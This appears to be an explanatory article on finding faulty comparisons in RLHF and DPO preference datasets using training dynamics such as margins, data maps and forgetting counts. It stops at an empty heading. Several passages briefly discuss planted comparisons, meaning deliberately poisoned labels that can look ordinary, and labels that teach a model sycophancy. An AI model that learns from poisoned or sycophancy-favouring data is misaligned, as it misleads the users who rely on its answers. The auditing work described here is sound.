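# Auditing Preference and Reward Datasets through Per-Example Training Dynamics

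## What does a preference dataset contain, and what can be wrong with it?

A developer first trains a language model to continue text, then tunes it to give answers that people find useful. The tuning usually uses preference data, a large set of comparisons that each contain a prompt, two model responses, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses. The language model then learns to write responses that score well, so if the labels favour long answers, it learns to write long answers.

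Public preference datasets contain from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand comparisons, so hardly anybody reads one in full. An audit tries to find the comparisons that shouldn't be there. One family of methods tracks how a model learns each comparison during training, assuming that it will learn bad ones late, or learn them and then forget them. Another estimates how much each comparison made the finished model worse. Both need some idea of what makes a comparison bad, which is hard to define.

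### One comparison and its label

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison from Anthropic-HH, a dataset that Anthropic began releasing in 2022. After asking for the ingredients of a basic chocolate cake, a user asks whether they can leave out the vanilla extract. The chosen response calls vanilla essential and tells the user not to omit it. The rejected response leaves the choice to the user and adds that the cake will still taste good if the chocolate is good. Many bakers would prefer the rejected response. The training data don't include the reason for the choice or how strong the preference was.

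In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic paid workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with its models and choose between two responses at each turn. In one task, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so a developer has to reverse those choices before training a model to be harmless. The dataset contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect it a lot.

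NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets also use paid annotators, with more checks. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports using about 200 annotators in the United States, with at least two human reviews of each annotation. In a later release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3.

The labels in UltraFeedback come from OpenAI's GPT-4, not from people. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took about 64,000 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Any two responses to the same prompt with different scores then form a comparison. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, mentions two other sources of labels. ChatGPT users pick between two answers side by side, and programs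 build comparisons by rule. For example, a program can ask for a text in all lowercase, ask again without that condition, and mark the response that obeys as chosen.

### From a label to a margin

A reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The standard way to train it uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

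P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, the model gives the label a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. At +2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. At −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the margin.

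The push a comparison gives the scores during training is also proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.12 at a margin of +2 and 0.88 at −2. A comparison at −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one at +2. This makes wrong labels especially harmful, because once a reward model has learned some correct preferences, mislabeled comparisons tend to have negative margins.

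A negative margin doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though. The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a draw from a population of choices, and a label with a margin of −2 still has a 12% chance of being drawn. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted very well how often held-out labels favored the lower-scored response. So even an excellent reward model will give negative margins to a fair number of sincere labels.

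Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, of weight β, for drifting away from a reference model π₀ (normally the language model as it stood before this stage). The ideal solution has a known form:

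π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives to response y, and Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a comparison share a prompt. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves

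DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen|x)/π₀(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the language model as its own reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π₀), and the margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7, and the model assigns the label a probability of about 67%. An auditor who has the log-probabilities of both responses under π and π₀ can run any check that uses margins, just as with a reward model.

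At the start of DPO, the model being trained and the reference model are normally identical, so every margin is zero. A negative margin later means that training has moved the model from its starting point towards the rejected response, although the model may still assign the chosen response a higher probability.

### Faults and disagreements

Take a comparison in which the chosen response looks worse than the rejected one. It could have come about in four quite different ways.

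An annotator may mislabel a pair by accident. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, inattention and questions beyond the annotator's expertise as causes. These errors don't systematically favor one kind of response, and they mostly make a model less certain.

An annotator may also choose a response deliberately, but for a reason other than quality. Min and colleagues study two such biases, a preference for longer responses and a preference for sycophantic ones, which agree with the user or flatter at the cost of accuracy or usefulness. In one of their comparisons, a user thanks the assistant for analysing a story. The chosen reply offers sympathy for an unhappy experience and then relationship advice, while the rejected reply is "You're welcome!" Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses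 containing web addresses that did not work, since few people checked them. Models that label data have biases too. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models, including its own. Biased labels are consistent with one another, so a model learns them easily.

A comparison can also be planted, meaning that somebody inserted or relabelled it on purpose to change what the model learns. Its text can look ordinary. Min and colleagues imitated biased labelling by flipping 4.17% of the labels in a training set to favour the more sycophantic response. Of the four comparisons their method ranked as most harmful, one had a flipped label and three had the crowdworker's original label. All four reward sycophancy, so the rewarded behaviour doesn't reveal which label was flipped.

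The remaining possibility is honest disagreement, which is not a fault. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading samples of these comparisons, they concluded that taste or an underspecified prompt plays a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses were a cause in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. One prompt, for example, asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints a command prompt and waits. Both are fair readings of a vague request. An audit that deletes every label most people would reject will therefore delete minority preferences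 as well as mistakes.

The same two texts and label can have any of these histories, so an auditor needs to ask whether the label is wrong, what it teaches, and who put it there. Answering one of these questions settles the others less often than one might expect. A correct label can still teach a bad habit, such as favouring long responses, if the better response is also the longer one throughout the dataset. Someone can also plant a comparison with a label that any honest annotator would have given. A second opinion on the two responses helps answer the first question, and the behaviour of a trained model helps answer the second. The third may require records of who labelled what and when.

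### How much noise there is

Nobody has a reliable count of the wrong labels in the large public datasets. Researchers have only rates of agreement between judges and estimates made by software.

Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' labels with those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 comparisons and found about 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports higher agreement for OpenAI's contractors, at 72.6% for those who labelled the training data and 77.3% for a separate group. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators who could also call a tie agreed on 70% of 209 comparisons and made opposite choices on only 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the responses.

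The share of wrong labels implied by 63% agreement depends on why the researchers and annotators disagreed. If the researchers never erred, 37% of the labels are wrong. If both sides erred independently and equally often, each erred about 24% of the time. If every disagreement was a matter of taste, the error rate could be close to zero.

Filtering out disagreements also raises the reported agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily. But they computed it after keeping only the three closest annotations for each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three lay far apart. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation for the earlier HelpSteer2 and got 0.389,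 though some of the gap may be because those annotators scored each response separately.

Software can estimate label errors without human review. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags items whose labels a trained classifier rates as unlikely. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often an independent reward model ranks the two responses in the same order as the dataset does.

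| Dataset | Labels from | Agreement between judges | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Crowdworkers | 63% with researchers (Bai and colleagues) | 39.0% of items flagged (Pan and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 59.7% with single human judges, 68.6% with their majority; chance is 33% (Cui and colleagues) | 6.1% of items flagged (Pan and colleagues); reward model disagrees on 20–30% (Djuhera and colleagues) |
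| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | For HelpSteer2, kappa 0.389 with all annotations kept (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.6% of items flagged (Pan and colleagues); reward model disagrees on 20–30% (Djuhera and colleagues) |

The two estimates for UltraFeedback differ by a factor of three to five, so at least one of them is measuring something besides wrong labels. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that many of the mismatches come from nearly identical responses, which could be ranked in either order. The 39% for Anthropic-HH also needs care, because the method judges each response separately. It therefore covers 321,600 items, about twice the number of comparisons. A response that beat a poor rival and one that lost to a good rival may be equally good, so labeling the first good and the second bad will look inconsistent even if both comparisons were judged correctly.

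Anthropic-HH is probably noisier than the other datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes a test in which researchers swapped a growing share of labels and measured how soon the reward model's predictions moved towards 50%. They did so sooner on Anthropic-HH than on most of the other datasets, which suggests that it already contained more noise, though it also has more pairs of similar responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work for an often-repeated figure about preference data in general, that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, and adds that there is no true label for each comparison to check this against.

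More checking alone would not solve this last problem. Anthropic largely let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so there is often no rule to check a label against. Lambert adds that people's preferences change during labelling and with how a question is asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotations express no preference at all. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from its data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A second round of review can show that reviewers disagree with a label, but whether the label is wrong may depend on whom the reviewers represent.

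### Scoring an audit

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 comparisons in a dataset are faulty. The base rate, the share of comparisons that are faulty, is 5%. A detector flags 400 of the faulty comparisons and, by mistake, 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Its recall, the share of faulty comparisons it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged comparisons that are faulty, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. Flagging at random would give a precision of 5%, so the detector is useful, but about seven in ten of the comparisons it gives a reviewer are sound.

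Researchers often report a third number, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty comparison above a random sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The detector above, which gives only yes-or-no outputs, has an AUC of 0.85. If the base rate falls to 1%, the same detector flags 80 of the 100 faulty comparisons and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Recall is still 80% and the AUC is still 0.85, but precision drops to about 7%. Without a base rate, the AUC is therefore a poor guide to how much an auditor will have to read, especially when looking for planted comparisons, which may be very rare.

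Computing any of these numbers requires knowing which comparisons are faulty. Experimenters usually know because they introduced the faults themselves, as Min and colleagues did when they flipped labels in a training set of 15,000 comparisons. Experimenters then treat the other labels as correct, although some were surely wrong to begin with. If a detector flags one of those original errors, it counts as a false alarm, so measured precision can be too low. Measured recall can be too high, because it covers only the kind of fault that the experimenters thought to introduce.

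## What do data maps and forgetting counts record during training?

When a model trains on the same data several times, an auditor can record the probability the model assigns to each example's label on each pass. The series of probabilities for an example is called its training dynamics. Researchers first studied training dynamics in classification, where every example has one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" for a film review. Most of the evidence still comes from classification, and the scores must be adapted somewhat before they work on preference comparisons.

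Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* why the series should reveal wrong labels. Suppose somebody has labelled a photo of a bird "dog". Training on this photo makes the network more likely to predict "dog" for it, but training on correctly labelled photos of similar birds makes the network more likely to predict "bird". The network can fit the wrong label only by memorising the photo, which usually takes longer than learning a pattern that many photos share. Until it has memorised the photo, it gives the wrong label a low probability.

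### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model of that period, on four language-understanding datasets. They trained for five or six epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. After each epoch they recorded the probability p that the model gave to each example's label, and summarised the series in three numbers:

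confidence = the average of p over the epochs

variability = the standard deviation of p over the epochs

correctness = the share of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label

A data map plots every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one. Most examples sit at the top left, where the model gives the label a high probability throughout training. Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy-to-learn. Hard-to-learn examples are at the bottom left, where the probability stays low. Ambiguous examples are on the right, where the probability swings from epoch to epoch. Some hard-to-learn examples are clearly mislabeled. One from WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences, describes how Jason, unlike Joel, ended up deep in debt because ___ handled money badly, and the recorded answer is Joel instead of Jason.

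To test whether wrong labels collect at the bottom left, the researchers flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained. They flipped only easy-to-learn examples, to avoid choosing ones whose labels were already wrong. The flipped examples moved to much lower confidence and somewhat higher variability. A linear classifier that used only the confidence score then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a balanced test set. A classifier that used only variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Flipping only easy examples made a perfect score more likely, because a wrong label stands out most on an example that is otherwise easy.

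In a test closer to a real audit, they ran the same classifier on the original, unflipped labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of roughly 550,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

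That is good precision, but the same figures imply low recall. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are faulty, the classifier missed about 5,200 faulty examples and caught about 21. For SNLI, it caught roughly a third of the faulty examples. These estimates are rough because the samples held at most 50 examples of each kind and "faulty" includes sentences that were merely unclear. Still, an auditor who reads only the very bottom of a data map should expect to miss many faults.

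Confidence also correlates with agreement between annotators. SNLI's development set has five annotations per example, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators had often disagreed on the low-confidence examples. Given an example's confidence, its variability added little information about agreement. The low-confidence region at the bottom of the map therefore contains honest disagreements as well as errors, which is a problem for preference data, where annotators often disagree.

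### Forgetting events

Two years before data maps, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, kept a coarser record, noting only whether the network classified each example correctly. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. Checking the whole dataset after every update would take far too much computation, so they checked each example only when it came up in training. This adds almost no computation, because training produces the prediction anyway, but it can miss events that happen between checks.

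"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" defines an example as unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. About 92% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was unforgettable in all five training runs. The share was 31% in CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photos in ten classes. Deleting 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten images, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

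To test label noise, Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The most forgotten images were the ones with changed labels, and none of those images was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the difference, not something odd about the pictures. When sorting images, the researchers treated any image that the network never learned as forgotten infinitely often. This choice matters a great deal for preference comparisons.

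Their ranking of the images also took time to stabilize. Training ran for 200 epochs, and the order resembled the final one reasonably well after 25 epochs and closely after 75.

### Three refinements

A forgetting count does not record how wrong the network was. Pleiss and colleagues measure this with logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. They define an example's margin as the logit of its recorded label minus the largest logit among the other labels. The example's area under the margin (AUM) is the average of this margin over the training epochs. They found that the margins of a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one can cross several times during training, while their running averages separate after the first few epochs.

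The AUM method also includes a way to choose a cut-off. Before training, it moves a random sample of images into an extra, made-up class. The network can fit these threshold samples only by memorising them, so their margins resemble those of mislabelled images. The method flags any other image whose AUM falls below the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs. A second run, with different threshold samples, checks the images that served as threshold samples in the first. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorised the difficult images, so together they take about as much compute as training once.

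When many labels were changed at random, precision and recall both stayed at 90% or above on three image datasets. CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) were hardest when there was little label noise. Recall dropped sharply when the errors were systematic, with 30% or 40% of the images in each class labelled as one particular neighbouring class, because the network had begun to learn the error as a pattern.

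Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, asked how early such a signal appears. Their EL2N score is the length of the error vector, the network's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. They measured it a few epochs into training and averaged it over ten runs from different random starts, since scores from a single run worked less well. They designed the score to choose which images to keep, and training on only the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy.

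The most useful images and the mislabelled ones therefore both get high scores and sit next to each other at the top of the ranking. In one experiment, Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which band of scores to include. Accuracy rose as the band moved towards harder images, until it reached the very hardest. The best band left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels. The first version of their paper also reported success for a related score measured before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found that this result could not be reproduced and traced it to a software bug. Paul and colleagues then corrected their paper.

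Another way to separate useful hard examples from wrong ones is to measure how quickly the model forgets them once it stops training on them. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a dataset in two and trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly. They then continued training it on only the second half and recorded, for each first-half example, the epoch after which the network no longer classified it correctly. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it did not forget most of the examples that were merely complex.

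Their theoretical analysis, in a simplified linear model, explains the difference. The second half contains many correctly labelled examples that resemble the mislabelled one, and training on them moves its prediction back towards the true label. A rare example resembles almost no examples in the second half, so training on that half does little to move its prediction away from its label. The method also worked on text. The researchers listed ten film-review sentences that BERT, another language model, forgot within three epochs of the second round. All ten had wrong labels, including "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

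Maini and colleagues also compared several scores on datasets in which they had changed 10% of the labels. The numbers are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch at which the network learns the example for good | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Cumulative confidence in the label during training | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
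| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning time and second-split forgetting time combined | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Plain forgetting counts do worse than guessing on two of these datasets, which seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learns many mislabelled images very late, leaving little time to forget them. They also trained their networks only until every image was fitted, for at most 100 epochs. Ordinary confidence does about as well as second-split forgetting here, without a second round of training. The stronger argument for the second round concerns hard but correct examples. Deleting the images that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than deleting images at random, while deleting the quickly forgotten ones improved accuracy when the labels were noisy.

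Second-split forgetting depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A large network can learn the new half of the data without forgetting any of the first half if the steps in the second round are very small, but it forgets all of the first half if they are very large.

### The same scores on comparisons

A comparison has no class label, but σ(margin), the probability the model gives to the recorded preference, can replace the class probability in every formula above. The model counts as correct when the margin is positive.

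The argument about birds and dogs also applies to preference comparisons. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives how a comparison's margin changes during a simplified form of DPO. Comparisons with similar internal representations strongly affect each other's margins, raising them if they express the same preference and lowering them if they don't. If an annotator accidentally swaps the label on one of many similar comparisons, the others will push that comparison's margin down.

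Suppose an auditor saves a reward model at five checkpoints and computes σ(margin) for three comparisons each time:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(margin) at checkpoints 1 to 5 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.82, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.35, 0.75, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.18, 0.35 |
| Confidence (average) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Variability (standard deviation) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Correctness | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
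| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Area under the margin (average margin) | 1.50 | 0.12 | −0.93 |
| EL2N at checkpoint 2, one run | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

Pair A is easy to learn. Pair B is ambiguous. The model learns it at the second checkpoint, forgets it at the third, then learns and forgets it once more. Pair C is hard to learn and the most likely of the three to have a wrong label. The model never learns pair C, so the pair's forgetting count is zero, the same as pair A's. An auditor who sorts by the plain count would read pair B first and might never reach pair C.

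Counting never-learned comparisons as forgotten infinitely often, as Toneva and colleagues did, puts pair C at the top. But this fix is fragile. If pair C had ended at 0.55 instead of 0.35, the model would have learned it only at the end, and it would count as unforgettable even though its confidence would rise only from 0.29 to 0.33. Maini and colleagues saw the same weakness in images that the network learned late.

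Counting the checkpoints at which the model disagrees with the label is safer than counting forgetting events. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls each disagreement a "wrong event" and points out that forgetting counts stay at zero early in training for easy images with wrong labels. The number of wrong events carries the same information as correctness, which measures how often the model agrees with the label. Pairs A, B and C have 0, 3 and 5 wrong events.

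Several scores that differ for images are almost the same for comparisons. A comparison has only one alternative to the recorded preference, so the area under the margin is simply the average margin. The error vector has two entries of equal size, so EL2N equals √2 × (1 − σ(margin)), where 1 − σ(margin) is the push that the comparison gives the scores during training. At any single checkpoint, margin, probability and EL2N therefore rank the comparisons in the same order of difficulty. EL2N adds the advice to measure early and average over several runs. Averaging helps because a single measurement can mislead, as in the table, where pair B looks easier than pair A at the second checkpoint though it is the least stable of the three.

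Threshold samples are harder to adapt to preference data, because a comparison can't be assigned to a made-up extra class. The obvious substitute is to swap the labels of a random sample and see how low their margins fall, but this corrects any label that was already wrong. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, about 10% of the threshold samples will be correctly labelled, and the 99th percentile will probably fall among them. That cut-off would be much too high and would flag a large share of correctly labelled comparisons. An auditor would have to use a lower percentile, and choosing it requires a rough estimate of how many of the original labels are wrong.

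Using margins instead of right-or-wrong counts can also change the result. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic-HH with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped. The average margin did not track the share of comparisons ranked correctly. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin for a model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, but it took about 33% to do so for one based on the larger Gemma-2-2B. With half the labels swapped, so that they held no information, the scores still correlated with response length. A map from a model trained on very noisy data may therefore partly sort comparisons by whether the chosen response is longer.

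For DPO, the same formulas apply to the margin between implicit rewards. Because all margins start at zero, the first few checkpoints can be almost uninformative. The margins also scale with β, so a cut-off that works for a reward model won't necessarily work for DPO.

A comparison low on the map can also reflect a minority preference. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) followed DPO training on data with conflicting preferences and found that margins rose for the majority's preferences, while the minority's stayed negative and kept falling. Pair C roughly follows the minority pattern over its first four checkpoints. Second-split forgetting probably wouldn't distinguish a minority label from a wrong one, because the second half of the data would contain many similar comparisons labeled with the majority's preference, and training on these would push the model away from both. Pair A's record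 also proves little, because models easily learn consistent label biases and some planted comparisons.

### Maps of preference data

Very little published work applies these methods directly to preference data, and none seems to use forgetting counts. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a data map. It records each comparison's loss over several epochs of reward-model training and plots comparisons by average loss, variance of the loss and accuracy. Loss is −log σ(margin), so these axes are closely related to confidence, variability and correctness, though loss gives more weight to comparisons that the model gets badly wrong.

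The researchers found the familiar regions of the data map. Most comparisons had a low average loss and were labeled robust. A non-robust group, which included pairs like C, had high loss and low accuracy. An ambiguous group, which included pairs like B, had widely varying losses and predictions near chance. When the researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs, they found a number whose two responses people would struggle to tell apart.

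They then trained a reward model on a subset from each group, with each subset half the size of the full dataset. They used each reward model to tune a language model and had GPT-4 compare its responses with reference answers. On helpfulness prompts from Anthropic-HH, the language model tuned with robust comparisons won 40.7% of the time and lost 21.6%. The full dataset gave 32.0% wins and 25.0% losses, non-robust comparisons gave 20.3% and 30.0%, and ambiguous comparisons gave 25.3% and 47.4%.

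The result for ambiguous comparisons is the opposite of what Swayamdipta and colleagues found. In their experiments, a model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande reached 87.6% accuracy on an outside test, slightly better than the 86.0% for a model trained on the full dataset. A likely reason is that most WinoGrande sentences have a right answer that the model can find, though with difficulty. When two chatbot responses are about equally good, there may be no right answer to find. If so, the advice from classification to keep ambiguous examples may not transfer to preference data.

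The experiment measures how useful each group is for training, not how many of its labels are wrong. Nobody flipped labels and counted how many landed in the non-robust group. Zhang, Jing and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the reward model used to judge the labels was trained on them. When they used a single reward model to filter its own training data, it tended to keep the comparisons that agreed with its existing errors. They got better results by training two reward models and using each to select training data for the other.

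### When each comparison appears only once

Most of these scores assume several passes through the data, but developers often train on preference data for one epoch, or two at most, partly to save compute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, lists one epoch for a reward model whose weights were all trainable, and two for smaller models trained with LoRA, which updates only a small number of added weights. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, gives another reason to stop early, reporting that reward models memorise so heavily that their performance collapses on a second epoch over the same data.

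With a single epoch, the ordinary training log contains one margin per comparison. Variability and forgetting counts are then zero for every comparison, because measuring either takes at least two observations. Training computes each margin just before the model learns from that comparison, so memorisation of the comparison can't have inflated it. But the margins aren't comparable with one another, because a barely trained model scored the first comparisons and a nearly finished one scored the last. In DPO, every comparison in the first batch gets a preference probability of exactly 0.5, whatever its label.

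An auditor can instead save checkpoints during the epoch and score the whole dataset at each one. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest measuring every few steps rather than every epoch, and ignoring the first few steps, before training settles down. By a common rule of thumb, scoring an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so five checkpoints add roughly the compute of 1.7 epochs. With five evenly spaced checkpoints, the model has already trained on a comparison from the first fifth of the data at all five, but on one from the last fifth only at the last. The early comparison may look easier for that reason alone. Judging each comparison only against others from the same part of the epoch would help, as would repeating the run with the data in a different order.

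The auditor could also train for extra epochs, because the audited model doesn't have to be the one that the developer releases. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained for five epochs on HelpSteer2, about as many as Swayamdipta and colleagues used for their maps. But if the model memorises the data on the second pass, the later checkpoints will give nearly every label a high probability, and pair C will start to look like pair A. The auditor would then have to stop early. That may not change the map much, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that maps from shortened training correlated well with those from full training.

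Using a smaller model would reduce the compute needed for the extra passes. Pleiss and colleagues found a 98% rank correlation between the AUM rankings of different image networks, which is encouraging. But Swayamdipta and colleagues warn that the same example can fall in different regions of the map when a different model is used, and nobody has shown that the same comparisons are hard for small and large reward models.

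The remaining option is held-out scoring, in which the auditor trains on part of the data and scores the rest. If the data is split in half, one model trains on each half and scores the other, and the two training runs together take about as much compute as one ordinary epoch. Neither model has trained on the comparisons it scores, so memorisation does not affect the scores, but each model learns from only half the data. The auditor gets one margin per comparison instead of a time series, which may be enough. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks comparisons by preference strength, the margin by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, without tracking forgetting. The 20% of comparisons with the lowest strength made the reward model significantly worse on test data.

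## Does a hard comparison mean a wrong label?

A comparison counts as hard if a model learns its label late or predicts it badly. The label may be wrong. The comparison may also be contested, because sensible people choose differently; demanding, because seeing why the chosen response is better takes a skill the model lacks; or rare, with few others like it in the dataset. An auditor who deletes the hardest comparisons will probably delete some of each kind. Two teams flipped the hardest labels instead of deleting them and got opposite results.

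### Learned step and validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that most hard comparisons are sound but beyond the model's ability. They measure difficulty during DPO by the learned step, the earliest step after which the margin stays above 0.4. A margin of 0.4 means the model gives the label a probability of about 60%. If a comparison's margin passes 0.4 at step 200, drops back below it at step 350 and passes it for good at step 500, its learned step is 500. They compute the learned step only on held-out comparisons, so the order in which the model sees the data can't distort it.

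Researchers tracked 300 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten samples of training data for each. The models learned the comparisons in much the same order every time, so difficulty is not just an accident of shuffling. But a comparison with a wrong label would also be learned late in every run, so a stable order doesn't show that the labels are right.

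Computing the learned step means scoring the comparisons after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues replace it with validation loss, which is a comparison's DPO loss under models that weren't trained on it. They randomly split the dataset in half three times and train one reference model on each half, for six in total. Each comparison then has three validation losses, one from each split, which they average. The rank correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of the four models.

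They then trained models on comparisons sorted from easy to hard. The models' answers improved at first, then got worse when training reached the hard comparisons. Training on only the easier comparisons worked about as well in shuffled order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

The paper's method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, it raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The paper reports these gains as 9 to 16%, meaning percentage points.

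Other researchers have had mixed results with Selective DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues reran it on Llama-3-8B in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) and also saw a large gain in win rate, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the gain vanished when they corrected for answer length. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, Selective DPO won 1.1% of the time, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues did find gains after correcting for length, though they acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

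### Flipping the hardest labels

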